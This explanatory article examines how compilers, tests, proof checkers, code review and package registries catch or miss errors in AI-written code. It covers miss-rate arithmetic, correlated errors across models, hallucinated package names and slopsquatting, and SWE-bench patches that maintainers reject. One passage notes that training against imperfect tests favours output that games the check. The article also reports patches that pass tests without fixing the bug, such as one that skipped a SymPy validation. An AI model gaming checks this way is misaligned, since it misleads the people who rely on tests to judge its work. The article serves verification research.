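# When an Existing Check Makes Unreliable AI Output Safe to Use

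## What a check can and cannot remove

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write program code, mathematical proofs and professional documents, and some of what they write is wrong. Much of this output goes through a check, a step that accepts or rejects it, before it is used. These checks are often older than the AI, because people make mistakes too. A check compares the output with a specification, which states what the output must do.

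Four checks are very common in programming and mathematics. A compiler translates a program's text into instructions that a machine can run, and it rejects text that breaks the rules of the programming language. It does not check whether the program does what the programmer intended, so a program that compiles can still compute the wrong answer. A test suite is a collection of programs that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it into the shared code. A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. It checks the proof against the statement as typed, which may not be the statement the writer intended.

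A check does not make the AI more accurate. It rejects some of the AI's output, and the user has to know how much of the rest is still wrong.

### How wrong output gets through

A false acceptance is a wrong output that passes the check. This can happen when the check examines the wrong property. Suppose a client wants prices rounded up, but the programmer reads the request as "round to the nearest cent", and the tests also check for rounding to the nearest cent. More test inputs would not expose the mistake, because the program would pass every test. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) sums this up as "consistency is not correctness", because two things based on the same misreading can agree with each other and both be wrong. A valid proof of a wrongly written theorem fails in the same way.

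A check can also examine the right property on too few inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion possible inputs, and a test suite might try a few dozen. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which the task was to return only the positive numbers from a list. One AI-written solution also converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

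Finally, even a well-designed check doesn't help if people or machines don't carry it out properly. For example, a reviewer might approve a change without reading it, or a script might report success because the tests never started.

These failures need different repairs, so it helps to know which one has occurred. Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, separated the first two for AI-written tests. A test "triggers" a fault if the faulty program and a correct one give different outputs on its input. It "detects" the fault only if its expected result also exposes the difference. Test suites that ran every statement triggered about 33% of the faults, and suites that exercised every branch triggered 39%. Both detected only 1–2%. When the input triggered a fault, the expected result was nearly always wrong, so more inputs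 of the same kind would have achieved little. The percentages look worse than they would in everyday practice because the study kept only the hardest fault for each task, 6,066 in all.

### The share of accepted output that is wrong

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, and let *a* be the share of right outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a share *em* is then wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − *e*)*a* is right and accepted. So:

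wrong share of what is accepted = *em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*)

Take 1,000 outputs and a check that never rejects a right one, so that *a* = 1.

| Wrong before the check (*e*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones accepted | Wrong share of what is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 10 | 800 | 1.2% |
| 20% | 40% | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 5% | 47.5 | 50 | 49% |

The check removes 95% of the wrong outputs in both the first row and the last. The only difference is that the tasks in the last row are harder, so the AI gets one in twenty right instead of four in five, and the share of accepted outputs that are right falls from almost all to about half. A team that learns to trust its tests on routine jobs and then gives the AI difficult ones can move from the first row to the last without changing the tests.

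The same formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that an accepted output is wrong are the odds before the check, *e*/(1 − *e*), multiplied by *m*/*a*. If *e* is 20%, a miss rate of about 4% is enough to reduce the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to 1%. If *e* is 95%, reaching 1% requires a check that misses only about one in 1,900 wrong outputs. If *m* is zero, no accepted output is wrong, whatever the value of *e*, which is why a proof checker works even with a producer that is nearly always wrong. Stroebl and colleagues class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers for this reason and class unit tests, which exercise small pieces of a program, as imperfect verifiers.

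Assuming *a* = 1 is generous, because real checks also reject some right outputs. If *m* is larger than *a*, the check raises the share of wrong outputs. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports on test suites that four recent models wrote from a specification alone. The suites by Anthropic's Fable 5 accepted a correct human program 56% of the time but rejected only 13% of wrong ones, which puts *m* near 87%. With *e* at 20%, filtering through such a suite would raise the wrong share to 28%. The suites by GLM-5.2 rejected 84% of wrong programs and would lower the share to about 9%, but they would also discard more than half of the correct programs. The samples are small (seven code repositories for Fable 5's rejection rate, twenty for GLM-5.2's), so the ranking of the models means little. It seems safe to conclude that *a* can be far below 1, since all four models' suites accepted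 the correct program only 30–56% of the time.

### Retrying until something passes

AI output is easy to produce, so a user whose program fails the tests can keep asking for new ones until one passes. This is called resampling. With a perfect check, it would be a way to turn a weak model into a strong one.

With an imperfect check, each new attempt is another chance for a right output to pass and also another chance for a wrong one. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Write *s* = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em* for the chance that a single attempt passes. After *N* attempts, the chance of ending up with a right output is

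((1 − *e*)*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The first factor is the share of passing programs that are right, and it does not depend on *N*. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. For the hard tasks in the table, with *e* at 95% and *m* at 5%, one attempt passes about 10% of the time, and most failures are visible because the tests reject them. The chance that something passes rises to 64% after ten attempts and 99% after fifty. After fifty attempts at each of a hundred such tasks, about 51 tasks have a right program and 48 have a wrong one that passed the tests.

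A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes this worse, because the easy ones pass early and the programs accepted later come mostly from the hard ones. Suppose half the tasks have *e* = 20% and half have *e* = 95%, with *m* = 5% throughout. After one attempt, about 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the user keeps going until every task has an accepted program, 25% are wrong.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They had models write 200 solutions for each task in HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They used its original tests as the check and a much larger test suite to determine which solutions were right. They then scored each strategy, giving one point for a right program, a penalty for a wrong one that passed, and nothing if no program passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they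 plotted, even though the scoring ignored computing time. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. Some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however often they tried. The models are old now, but the ceiling applies to any producer whose wrong outputs sometimes pass.

Retrying does help with the opposite fault, a check that rejects correct outputs. Iyengar studied an AI judge that filtered proposed bug fixes in real software projects. With one attempt per bug, the filter lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct fixes and there was no other attempt to use. With four or more attempts, a strict filter helped.

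### A miss rate holds only for the errors behind it

The value of *m* depends on the producer as well as the check, because it is an average over a particular population of wrong outputs and different producers make different mistakes. A value measured for one producer may not hold for another.

Iyengar found that, with the same tests on the HumanEval problems, the miss rate *m* was 1.5% for wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% for those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the miss rate correlated almost perfectly with ability. A likely reason is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are subtle. Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on *e*, so their report that weaker models produce more false positives is consistent with Iyengar's result. For example, about 3% of accepted programs are wrong for a strong model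 with *e* = 10% and *m* = 31%, compared with 12% for a weak model with *e* = 90% and *m* = 1.5%. So a better model usually gives better accepted output, but the improvement is smaller than its accuracy would suggest, and anyone who changes the model has to measure *m* again.

The same caution applies when AI replaces human authors, because most existing checks were developed around human mistakes. Reviewers know where colleagues tend to make mistakes, and test writers concentrate on the boundary cases that people forget. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared code by human developers with code by three models and found that the defects differed. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused parts, leftover debugging code and high-risk security flaws. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) found a similar split,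 with models very often copying a parameter from the task description into a function and then never using it. Both studies count what automatic scanners flag, which is only loosely related to whether a program gives wrong answers.

Hamidi and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Testers often judge a test suite by mutation testing, in which they make small artificial changes to a correct program and count how many of the changed versions the tests catch. Earlier research had found that tests which catch these artificial faults tend to catch real human ones. In their data, this link did not hold for AI faults. Mutation testing assumes that programmers err in human ways, so a high mutation score may overstate how well the tests catch faults in AI code.

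*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that language models' errors cluster tightly while human errors spread widely, and that tests built mainly from AI errors miss many human bugs. Because AI errors cluster, one gap in a check can let the same mistake through many times, and closing that gap can catch many errors at once.

Training can also raise *m*. If developers train a model by rewarding output that passes a check, the training favours any output that passes, including output that games the check by satisfying it without doing what it was meant to secure. Stroebl and colleagues raise this as a risk of training against imperfect tests. A miss rate measured before such training is weak evidence about the model afterwards.

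### When producer and check share mistakes

A check works worst on the kinds of errors it is prone to itself. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this by collecting faulty programs from five models, leaving out the most obvious faults, and asking each model to write tests for its own programs. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a fresh conversation, from the task description alone, caught about 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Hiding the code from the model therefore helps, but most of the faults still go uncaught, at least with models of this size. Shared misreadings of the task may also explain the strange figures for Fable 5's test suites, since the same model wrote both the tests and the wrong programs.

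People make the same mistakes too, even when they never speak to each other. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and their programs' outputs are put to a vote. Some also proposed testing software by accepting any output on which two versions agreed. Both uses assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

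Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with a trusted program. Individually the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. (This is also a lesson about too few inputs. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has an 82% chance of passing 200 random tests.)

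Each program's failure rate can be used to calculate how often two or more should fail on the same input if their failures are unrelated. The chance of a shared failure is one minus the chance that none fails, which is the product of the individual success rates, and minus the chance that exactly one fails. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that redid the calculation, puts the expected number of shared failures at 127. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

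Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in more than one program. For instance, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking that the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame.

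The experiment annoyed proponents of the method, and the two researchers later described it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as a test of one hypothesis, that programs fail independently. It used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers. But the result has held up when AI writes the programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which write and run code on their own, from several companies and in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, these programs had 429 shared failures, where independence predicts 115. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three. For a long,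 flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But in some groups most of the programs shared the mistake, so the wrong answer won the vote. The worst of these groups failed on 419 inputs.

Language models that judge answers rather than write programs show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a large set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. When better models are used to check each other, some of the gain in accuracy is therefore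 lost to this greater overlap. The overlap also distorts evaluation, because a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models by marking the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, supply the arithmetic for two such checks in a row. Let the miss rates be *m*₁ and *m*₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. The share of wrong outputs that both accept is

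*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)) √(*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two checks have miss rates of 10% and 5% and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.5%. If the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses, the pair misses 5%, and the weaker check adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text verdicts of different models, the pair misses roughly 2%. That is a useful improvement on 5%, but four times the rate for unrelated checks.

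Adding more judges does not solve this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors were independent, this would be expected on less than one item. Iyengar found that whether repeated judging helps depends on the material. On one set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Using the majority of nine verdicts on those problems raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly more than the acceptance of right ones, so *m*/*a* got worse. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote cut false acceptances by a quarter.

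Mixing models from different companies doesn't help much either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and let the programs vote. The vote achieved less than half of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and less than 0.3 of it when one model wrote all the programs. Gorbett and colleagues paired judges from different model families. With one method of reading the models' internal states, the correlation between the judges' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, it rose slightly. Each judge's accuracy mattered more than its family. A compiler, or a test suite that people wrote years before the AI was introduced, did not come from the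 model that wrote the code, so that model's misreading of the task cannot have shaped it.

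## Compilers, type checkers and invented package names

Programs in languages such as C++, Rust and TypeScript normally go through a compiler before they run, whoever wrote them. The compiler first parses the text and rejects grammar errors such as a missing bracket. It then looks up every name and rejects variables and functions that the program never declared. Next, a type checker works out the type of each expression, such as number or text, and rejects operations that don't fit that type.

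Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types. The program has to decide whether a piece of text represents a whole number. It converts the text to a number called `num`, and the model has written as far as `parseInt(num`. The built-in function `parseInt` reads a whole number from text. Here are five ways to continue:

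| Continuation | What it does | Compiler's response |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | ends the statement inside an open bracket | syntax error |
| `ber` | turns `num` into `number`, which the program never declared | undeclared name |
| `()` | calls a number as if it were a function | type error |
| `, 10)` | passes a number where `parseInt` needs text | type error |
| `.toString()` | converts the number to text first | accepted |

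CodeLlama 34B, an older open model, wrote the fourth one. The fifth passes, but the next line of the program can still be wrong. For example, that line might compare the whole number with the original. If it tests whether the two differ instead of whether they are equal, the program accepts 3.5 as a whole number and rejects 3. Every type is still right, so the compiler accepts this version too.

Rust's compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory. It rejects code that uses memory after the program has released it, or that changes data while another part is still reading it. C and C++ compilers usually accept such code, which is a common source of security holes. Some memory errors still get past Rust's compiler. A program that tries to read the twelfth item in a list of ten will often compile and then stop with an error when it runs. Programmers can also mark parts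 of a program as "unsafe", which permits operations that the compiler cannot verify. Python checks much less before a program runs, so a misspelt name usually causes an error only when the program reaches that line.

A compiler misses almost none of the errors it is built to find but almost all logic errors, so how much it helps depends on which kind the AI makes.

### Preventing type errors while the model writes

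A compiler checks a finished program, but Mündler and colleagues check types while a language model is still writing the code. The model produces text in small pieces called tokens, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes. In type-constrained generation, a second program checks whether the text, including the newest token, could still become a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the second program sets that token's probability to zero and draws again. An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it rejects nearly every unfinished program. The difficult part is deciding whether a half-written expression can still reach the type it needs. In `parseInt(num`, for example, `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text, so the method searches the operations available on a number for a chain that produces text, such as `.toString()`.

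The researchers tested six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and of MBPP, a similar set of problems. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors, so older methods that enforce only the grammar could prevent few of them. Type constraints cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed the tests rose much less, by a relative 3.5% when the models wrote programs from a description and 5% when they translated them from Python. The relative gain was 37% when the models repaired programs that had failed to compile, but every program in that task started with the kind of error the constraints are designed to prevent.

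The gains were small because most of the programs that failed their tests had already compiled. For example, Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the six models, wrote 636 HumanEval programs without constraints. About 130 failed the tests, but only 17 of these had failed to compile, so even a perfect type constraint could have fixed at most 17. Over both problem sets, the constraints made 21 more of its programs compile, and 15 of those were correct.

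The weakest model, Gemma 2 2B, did worse. The constraints made 99 more of its programs compile, but the pass rates imply that only about 15 of those were right. The other 84 or so were still wrong but no longer produced a compile error, which is worse for someone who relies on the compiler alone to catch mistakes.

### Different verdicts on the same C++ programs

A C++ program can compile and still contain many kinds of fault. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) collected 7,223 programs written by three open-weight models and 1,695 written by people, all for the same 851 programming-contest tasks. About 91% of the AI programs compiled, compared with 98% of the human ones. The researchers then applied three other kinds of check.

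Static analysers, here cppcheck and clang-tidy, search a program for suspicious patterns without running it. Sanitizers are instructions that the compiler adds to a program to report memory and arithmetic faults as it runs. A bounded model checker, here ESBMC, turns the program into logical formulas and searches for any input that would break a safety rule. It follows each loop for only a fixed number of rounds, ten in this study.

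| Check | AI programs flagged, by model | Human programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers (of programs that compiled) | 8.6–9.8% | 2.6% |
| cppcheck | 34–46% | 45% |
| clang-tidy | 28–34% | 59% |
| ESBMC (of programs it could decide) | 52–65% | 60% |

By the sanitizers, the AI code is clearly worse. By clang-tidy it is better, and by the other two there is little difference.

Most of cppcheck's findings concerned code quality rather than safety, and longer programs had more of them. Among programs of equal length, AI code was less likely than human code to get a warning.

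ESBMC checks every possible input, including those that the task rules out. One of the AI programs reads a number *n*, the length of a list, and computes *n* − 1. ESBMC reported an overflow for the most negative 32-bit integer, which cannot be the length of a list. In another program, a counter overflows after about two billion iterations of a loop. The sanitizers caught this on three of the eight test inputs, but ESBMC checked only the first ten iterations and reported success. ESBMC reached a verdict on only 40% of the programs. On most of the others, it timed out or could not parse the code.

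A sanitizer report nearly always indicates a real fault. But sanitizers can only detect faults triggered by the inputs someone runs, and a third of the tasks came with no test inputs.

The two methods hardly agree, even on programs where both produced a result. Of the 2,162 programs that ran on tests and got a verdict from ESBMC, the sanitizers flagged 219 and ESBMC flagged 1,280. Both flagged 120 of the same programs, slightly fewer than the about 130 expected if their verdicts were unrelated.

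The sanitizer result is the best evidence of the four because it records faults that actually happened. After adjusting for the task and for how many tests each program passed, Mahmud and colleagues estimated that the odds of a fault were about twice as high for AI code. The comparison favours the human programs, though, because the contests had already accepted them, while the AI programs were unfiltered first attempts. Among programs that passed all their tests, the order reversed, with faults in 1.8% of the AI programs (14 of 764) and 3.6% of the human ones (27 of 748). Only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, probably on the easier tasks, so this doesn't show that AI code is safer. It does suggest that much of the raw gap comes from programs that a test suite would have rejected anyway. The study's findings also don't cover the best current models, which are well ahead of the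 three it tested.

### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, code that other people have published for reuse. Python programmers install them from a public registry called PyPI and JavaScript programmers from one called npm, usually by typing a command with the package's name. Anyone can publish a package under a name that isn't taken, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's upload before it goes live.

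Language models sometimes write an install command for a package that doesn't exist. This is usually harmless, because the installer can't find the package and stops. It can become harmful if someone registers the name, as Eriksen's *npx Confusion* shows with a missing name that came from a tool's documentation rather than from an AI. Before the name is registered, the command fails with a "404 Not Found" error. Afterwards, the user gets a routine prompt asking whether to proceed, and nothing in it distinguishes a hostile package from a genuine one.

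The lookup catches invented package names only by accident. It checks whether a package with that name exists, but the user needs to know whether it is the right package. An invented name fails the lookup only until somebody registers it. An attacker can therefore raise the miss rate by registering invented names, without touching the model, the installer or the user's computer. This attack is called slopsquatting, a word Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

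A strict compiler doesn't make invented package names safe. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studies them in Rust, where a package can include a build script that runs before the compiler compiles the program that uses it. Python and JavaScript packages can also run code during installation.

### How often models invent names

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. To find out which packages each sample needed, they read any install commands in it and also asked the model, because the code alone doesn't always show this. They then compared the names with the full lists from PyPI and npm.

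Of the 2.23 million package names the models generated, 19.7% did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. These figures are lower bounds because an invented name counted as real if someone had already registered it.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can use the recurring names, because other users with similar questions are likely to get them too. Only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so a filter for misspellings would miss most of them.

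Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names did not exist, and 2.2–3.4% of the answers contained at least one such name. That is about the level of the commercial models of 2024, but the comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines. DeepSeek's open model was no longer worse than the others. Stronger models have come out since, and an agent that can look packages up might do better than these models, which worked from memory.

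In the 2024 data, 81% of the invented names appeared in only one model's output. But Churilov found 104 names that all five models invented, so one hostile package could reach customers of several companies. The same tendency to share mistakes also weakens voting between programs.

Memory seems to be a large part of the problem. Spracklen and colleagues found that models invented package names more often for recent topics. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports a much larger gap for code repositories, where models gave the wrong address for 92.4% of recent ones and 0.9% of old ones.

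### Has anyone exploited this?

In November 2026, Churilov checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. About 1% (25 of 2,282) had been registered within roughly six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. A registration can be harmless, since researchers also reserve names to protect people. If registration is unrelated to how often models produce a name, only two or three answers in 10,000 would contain an invented name that someone had since registered, but attackers would prefer the common names. Churilov's list of shared names had been online by accident for those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large rise. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

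The clearest case of an invented name spreading did no damage. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how a researcher at the security company Aikido registered an empty package called `react-codeshift` on npm in January 2026. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. A model had put it into a command in a file of instructions for AI agents, and people had copied the file without checking it. By the time the package was registered, 237 code repositories contained the command. Automated scanners download every new package on its first day, but this one continued to get one to four downloads a day afterward, which Eriksen attributes to agents following the instructions.

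Theft through hostile packages is well documented, and so are the package names that models invent, but the evidence linking the two is weaker and rests mostly on how the names look. Koi's *phantomraven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 hostile npm packages with more than 86,000 downloads, which stole programmers' passwords and access keys from August 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*, the attackers chose names that models tend to invent, but that doesn't establish how many victims got the name from a model. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026), published by the French news site Clubic, reports that attackers put nearly 800 hostile packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. Those names looked like typical inventions, but nobody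 has shown that models produce them.

### Defences and their limits

Spracklen and colleagues reject the usual advice to check that a package exists before installing it as a defence, because an attacker's package exists too. The check also fails when there is no attacker. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented package names and found a package for each on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The correct package for that is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables and was last released in 2012. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small local models invented were already on PyPI as low-quality packages or lookalikes.

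A crude lookup can also reject correct code. A Python program that uses the package PyYAML contains the line `import yaml`, so the name in the code differs from the name in the registry. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier version of the shared list for this reason.

A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a digital fingerprint, so that later installations get the same files. This protects a project from changes to packages it already uses. But it doesn't check new package names, and once a hostile package is installed, the lock file records it too, so later installations will include it.

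An allow-list permits only packages that someone has approved. It comes closest to checking the right property, because an attacker can't get a package onto the list just by publishing it. But it also blocks good packages until someone approves them. Spracklen and colleagues call the method blunt and note that it needs constant updating. It also depends on how carefully someone reviews each addition, and that person may be looking at a plausible name and an AI's explanation of why the project needs the package.

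Code review has a similar weakness. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026) describes a 400-line pull request that works, passes its automated tests and adds one line to the list of packages. A reviewer can easily overlook that line. If an agent has already installed the package to run the tests, the hostile code may have run before the review begins.

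Other defences try to stop the model from inventing names. Spracklen and colleagues retrained a DeepSeek model on the valid answers collected in their main experiment. This cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but also lowered the share of HumanEval problems it solved from 51% to 25%. Asking the same model to review its own package names only brought the rate down to 13.0%. Supplying package information along with the question works better than most alternatives. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that this lowered the average rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models, while three methods that change how the model picks its tokens raised it. *PackMonitor* (2026) restricts the model to permitted package names during generation, much as type constraints restrict types. If the permitted names come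 from the public registry, however, they include those of any hostile packages registered there.

Registries can also block invented package names so that attempts to install them keep failing. PyPI prohibits certain names, and when Churilov sent it an earlier list of more than a hundred names that more than one model had invented, its security team replied that outsiders could register only 41 of them. Blocking a name protects every user, including those who never check anything, but the registry has to know the name before an attacker registers it. Its own logs could help it find these names, since they record which missing packages people try to install.

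## Bug fixes that pass the tests but not the maintainers

A test suite runs the program, so it can catch logic errors that a compiler accepts. The best-studied case of human-written tests checking AI code is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is an issue (a bug report or request) that a programmer later resolved. AI companies adopted the set in 2024 as a standard measure of programming ability, and the best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026.

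### How the benchmark grades a fix

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the human fix. It writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests. The grader then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the human fix, so it checks whether the reported problem is gone. The second group, the regression tests, passes both before and after the human fix, so it checks whether the patch has broken something that used to work. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both groups.

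The tests come from the projects themselves. A programmer who fixes a bug usually adds or edits a few tests in the same pull request. The grader runs only the test files that this pull request changed (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*).

One of their examples shows how a bad patch can pass. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. A user reported that it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. The human fix corrected the faulty check, but an AI tool's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error message but also made SymPy accept imaginary coordinates in that mode. The patch passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover that case.

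### What maintainers accepted

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether the people who run these projects would merge the patches that pass the tests. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They accepted each one or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

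Reviewers disagree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a 34% acceptance rate became 50%. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected. The adjusted rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

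The two averages imply that about 58 of every 100 attempts passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 23 of those 58, or 33 after the adjustment. That leaves about 43% of the passing patches unmerged, which METR describes as roughly half. The baseline acceptance rate for human patches is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the unmerged share between a little under 30% and about 50%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

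METR lists several reasons not to read the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human programmers normally revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as had already happened with the merged human patches. The maintainers also had no automated tests or style checks to run, because the old versions of the projects no longer supported them. They may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look larger. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old. METR also expects that better instructions would remove many of the problems.

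The choice of check strongly affects how capable a model appears. Judged by the automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. METR estimates that this figure drops to about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks.

### Which rejections concern safety

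The maintainers chose among three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed to resolve the issue, it broke other code, or it worked but was badly written. The first two matter for safety because they mean a faulty patch passed the tests.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. Patches rarely broke other code, as Simon Ritter of the software company Azul remarked to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. The kinds of failure also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 replaced many outright test failures with patches whose only fault was poor quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved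 the quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

Poor quality is partly a matter of taste. Maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches, even though these had been good enough to merge once and the maintainers rated them, on average, 90% of the way to being mergeable. But some quality problems do create a risk for later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the other lines straight to the error output. The result on screen is identical, but if somebody later changes where the function sends its text, only the first line will go to the new place. A test of the current behaviour can't detect this problem, and the project's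 maintainer treated it as a reason to refuse the change.

An earlier and much smaller study gives a closer look at what passing patches lacked. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* reported on 18 tasks from two other large projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis, which had taken their maintainers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests:

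| Problem | Found in the four that passed |
|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 1 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 |
| Other quality problems | 2 |

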